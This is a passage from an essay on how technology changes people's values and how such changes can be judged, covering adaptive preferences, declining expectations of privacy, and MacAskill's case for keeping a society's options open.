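Actual satisfaction fell from 8 to 7, because people's wants grew faster than their means of satisfying them. On these scores the Industrial Revolution was a loss, but going back would be a bigger loss, since satisfaction would fall from 7 to 3. If we knew only which life each group preferred, and not by how much, we couldn't compare their satisfaction.

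### Changed beliefs and changed duties

People's beliefs about what is right can change without any change in what is right. If eugenics was always wrong, the many people who supported it in the early twentieth century were mistaken, and society corrected that mistake when it later rejected eugenics.

The right thing to do in a particular case can also change because the circumstances do. Nobody had a duty to decide when to switch off a ventilator before ventilators existed. Photographing a stranger in the street was fairly harmless when few people would ever see the picture, but it may wrong her if software can identify her from it. The principle that we shouldn't expose people to harm without a good reason hasn't changed.

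People who believe in moral facts can say that a change is a loss if it moves a society's beliefs further from the truth. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) suggests that people who don't believe in such facts can usually replace the "correct" view with the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. On either account, a whole society can be wrong about its values, before or after the change, though neither account identifies which beliefs are correct.

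### Wants that shrink to fit

In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, Elster discusses the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls wants that shrink to fit what is available adaptive preferences. If satisfying wants were all that mattered, keeping the grapes from the fox would do it no harm. But the fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them, so its dislike is a poor reason to keep them away. Elster also objects that if wants adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so the aim of satisfying them wouldn't help anyone choose between policies.

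The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. In LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Ingrid Robeyns quotes him as saying that a hungry, sick and homeless person can still be happy after learning "to take pleasure in small mercies".

In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Nussbaum describes women she met in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. They were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Before a government programme to raise awareness, they apparently felt no anger about this and didn't think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content and demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor. Judged by a satisfaction survey, the programme might have looked like a failure, yet Nussbaum reports that the women would not choose to go back.

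The people in Elster's industrial society would not go back either, so unwillingness to go back doesn't by itself prove that a change was good. But the women in Andhra Pradesh had learned something about their health that was true all along, whereas Elster's people had simply come to want more. When a technology changes what people want, it's worth asking how much of the change comes from learning and how much from getting used to something.

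Adapting to circumstances can also be sensible. A footballer who injures his knee may take up chess, come to prefer it and be glad that he does. Donald Bruckner argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) that many such preferences are fully rational, and that what matters is how the person appraises them. Eftekhari writes in *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) that philosophers disagree about what makes adaptive preferences a problem. One of them, Dale Dorsey, thinks adaptation is irrelevant and that some other standard must explain what is wrong with the bad cases.

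Observers can also see adaptation where there is none. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a worker at a brick kiln who did not protest when women earned less than men for heavier work. She may have wanted fair pay all along and seen no point in asking. The philosopher Serene Khader warns against mistaking a lack of options for a state of mind. Robeyns cites a British study in which past deprivation strongly influenced whether 16-year-olds stayed in full-time education when they had the option. But she also cites a review that found only limited support for the adaptation argument in poor countries.

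### Five possible standards

The easiest way to judge whether a change in values is a loss is by the values people held before it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a similar standard. He thought that we have a reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something slightly better, much as we keep an old friend after meeting someone wittier. Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, concludes from this that if technological progress threatens the balance of values people now live by, they may need to enhance their own bodies and minds to preserve it.

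The main difficulty with this standard is choosing a date. The values of 1950 came from earlier changes, some of them technological, and they included beliefs about women and race that few people would want back.

Judging a change by the values people hold afterwards respects those who have to live with the result. Nussbaum calls the view that all existing preferences count equally "subjective welfarism", and she thinks it starts from a real respect for persons. But it gives no reason to change Jayamma's wages, because she accepts them. It is even less useful for judging a technology that shapes preferences, because a product that made its users want nothing else would fully meet its standard.

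Informed reflection seems to avoid both problems, because it can overrule both the old values and the new ones. MacAskill relies on it when he translates talk of moral truth for people who don't believe in moral facts. But people have to start reflecting from the values they already have. If people from 1950 and people from 2050 would reach the same conclusions after enough thought, we have a standard that doesn't depend on the date. Otherwise, we still have to choose between the earlier values and the later ones. We also have to decide what counts as good reflection, and Nussbaum argues that any procedure we could accept would contain so many value judgements that it would amount to an account of what is good.

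It might be easier to judge how a change in values happened than what it led to. A fair process would be free and informed, and would let people revise the result. By this standard, the quiet changes that Nickel and colleagues compare to "seamless social contagion" are more suspect than changes debated in public, because people have less chance to object to them.

However, the fairness of a process doesn't determine whether the values it produces are good or cruel. Brazilian viewers never agreed to let a few scriptwriters influence how many children they had, but many of them may still have been better off with smaller families. Most people learned their original values as children, so hardly anyone acquired those freely either. If an unfair process discredits the new values, it also discredits many of the old ones.

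The remaining option is to name some goods that matter whatever people think of them. Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be, such as living in good health and moving about freely. A government that follows her list would ensure everyone has enough to eat, but would not stop anyone from fasting. On Khader's similar account, a preference is adaptive in the worrying sense if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and we don't think she would have formed it in better ones.

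Binder and Witt ask who gets to write such a list. They also expect new technology to change what belongs on it, unless it contains only a few basic needs. For example, Hopster (2022) notes in *Future value change* that sustainability became a widely shared value only in the last decades of the twentieth century, so a list from 1950 would probably have left it out. A short list is easier to defend, but it will miss many of the changes that worry critics of technology. It might include being able to see a doctor but probably not having an unhurried conversation with one.

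### The declining expectation of privacy

Phones, websites, cameras and cars now record much of what people do, and people expect less privacy than they once did. This can mean that they predict they will have less, or that they think they have a right to less. In 2015 Joseph Turow and colleagues reported a survey of about 1,500 Americans, in which 58 per cent both wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and had come to accept that they had little. These people still valued privacy, though they no longer predicted that they would have it.

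American courts have had to deal with this ambiguity because, since 1967, constitutional protection against searches has depended largely on whether a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy". In 1979 the Supreme Court considered what would happen if the government announced on national television that it would enter homes without a warrant. People might stop expecting privacy, but the court said they should not lose their protection, so it would need another standard. In 2001 it ruled that police needed a warrant to scan a house with a heat detector. The majority wanted to preserve the degree of privacy that people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted. But the ruling covered devices "not in general public use", so the protection might shrink as such devices become common.

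To compare the five standards, suppose that by 2070 nearly everyone sincerely doesn't mind constant data collection.

| Standard | Verdict | What the verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Values held before | A loss | Which earlier date we choose |
| Values held after | No loss | Whether people are content or only resigned |
| Informed reflection | Unclear | Whether people would still not mind if they knew how others used their records |
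| Fair process | Probably a loss | Whether people knew what they were giving up and could refuse |
| Goods independent of opinion | A loss if the records help officials to punish critics | Whether privacy, or something it protects, is on the list |

The date matters because privacy is important partly as a result of technology. When Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy in 1890, they were reacting partly to newspapers and instant photographs. Villagers a century earlier often had little privacy from their neighbours. Hopster adds that privacy has changed from a mainly physical idea to one about information. Nickel and colleagues report that Google's camera glasses led to further ideas of privacy, such as ones about being in public and forming memories. An apparent decline may therefore be partly a change in what people mean by "privacy".

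The evidence so far suggests that the process is often unfair. In a 2023 Pew survey, 56 per cent of Americans said they frequently agreed to privacy policies without reading them. Even those who read the policies often can't refuse without giving up a service they need for work or school. But some people understand that they are trading their data for a free map and think it is worth it. Khader's warnings apply here too, since an outsider could mistake a reasonable trade for a sign that people have come to want less privacy.

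The choice of standard matters most when judging the contented people of 2070. It matters much less for the resigned majority in Turow's survey, because what has happened conflicts even with the values they hold now. A critic can therefore object to much of today's data collection without settling which standard is right. Judging the change will be harder if resignation turns into contentment, and by then hardly anyone may be asking how to judge it.

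### The optimists' moral argument

Technology has also widened moral concern and freed people from customs that they or their children later rejected. As Hopster notes, birth outside marriage was a serious disgrace in England until the early twentieth century and now hardly matters morally, partly because of contraception. Several kinds of animal have also gained moral status.

Steven Pinker argues that cheaper books, especially novels, taught eighteenth-century readers to imagine other people's lives and so helped turn them against cruelties such as judicial torture. The timing fits, but much else was changing at the time. A smaller example comes from Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos with the women's organisation SEWA. In a 1992 remark that Nussbaum quotes, she said that poor women who saw videos of women like themselves employed as health workers gained confidence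 that they could learn to do the job too.

These cases test the five standards. Most people today are confident that a child should not suffer because its parents were unmarried. Judged by the values held before, the end of that stigma was a loss, and a society that had fixed its values in 1900 would have kept an injustice. The change might not meet a strict standard of fair process either, because the stigma faded without any general decision to end it, so neither standard can be enough on its own.

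Critics can reply that every generation sees history as progress because it judges the past by its own values. A society that had come to value efficiency above everything would likewise disapprove of the unhurried hospital wards of the past. Optimists therefore need better evidence than the approval of people who grew up with the new values. They have such evidence about the stigma against unmarried mothers, because many of these women and their children suffered under it and could say so at the time. The best evidence about a change such as shorter medical appointments would come from patients and doctors who had experienced both longer and shorter ones.

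Being able to predict the values of the future also wouldn't mean that people should adopt them early. In *The Normative Significance of Future Moral Revolutions* (2022), John Danaher and Jeroen Hopster identify eight ways the prospect of moral revolutions might affect people's present outlook, without endorsing any. The right response depends partly on how certain people are about what is coming and on their views about the nature of morality.

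### Why MacAskill wants to keep options open

If our values may be wrong and no standard can settle the matter yet, it seems sensible to avoid decisions that a wiser generation couldn't reverse. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill calls the aim "viatopia", a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares pursuing it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before they know where to go. He doesn't want a blueprint for a perfect society, because many past utopias look dystopian now and ours probably would to our descendants.

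He suggests that a society could keep its options open by making new global institutions explicitly temporary and postponing decisions about who owns space. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, he imagines that the country leading in AI pauses development for a month and then decides whether it needs longer. Hopster more modestly proposes that engineers look for realistic changes in values that would make a design harmful, and keep the design adaptable enough to cope with them.

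The argument depends on how much waiting improves a society's chance of ending up with the right values, and on how much is lost by waiting. Suppose the right values are worth 100 and the wrong ones nothing, and a society is 70 per cent sure that its present values are right. Fixing them for good is worth 70 on average. Suppose that waiting raises the chance of ending up with the right values to 80 per cent but loses 5, for instance because it delays useful inventions. Waiting is then worth 80 − 5 = 75 on average, so the society should wait.

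If the chance of ending up with the right values is only 70 per cent, waiting is worth 65 and locking in present values is better. Keeping options open therefore makes sense only if later choices are likely to be better than present ones. Competition and value capture are reasons to doubt that they will be, since both can change people's values without anyone reflecting on them. MacAskill recognises the problem, and wants to keep a wide range of futures possible and to have institutions that help people reflect and let better arguments win over time.

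Openness is also a value that people can reasonably dispute. A believer who is certain of a revealed truth has little reason to keep the alternatives available to her grandchildren. In the calculation, someone 95 per cent sure of her values would gain nothing by waiting, even if later choices were certain to be right. An open society also favours some ways of life over others. If its schools teach children to question every tradition, communities that depend on loyalty to a single tradition will tend to lose members.

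Efforts to keep a society open might also produce the kind of permanence they are meant to prevent. MacAskill's conditions for viatopia include institutions stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. He also imagines a convention that writes a constitution for one year and then renegotiates it. Jacob Watts, commenting on the proposal, points out that a series of longer- and longer-lasting constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in.

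Counting options doesn't avoid these disputes. The economist Robert Sugden has proposed judging people's situation by the range of options open to them, without asking which options are good. Binder and Witt object that a person might have gained options through fraud or even slavery, and cite evidence that beyond some point more choice doesn't make people better off. A society that remained free to bring back slavery would have one more option than a society that had ruled it out, but few people would consider that an advantage. People need some other standard to decide which options are worth keeping.

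The best reason to keep a society's values open to change is that people who keep too many options open can usually close some later, whereas people who fix the wrong values may never get another chance. This argument is weaker if someone else is about to close the options first. MacAskill notes that refusing to lock in good values could look reckless to someone who fears a future fascist regime, and that a fascist could make the same argument about liberal democracy.
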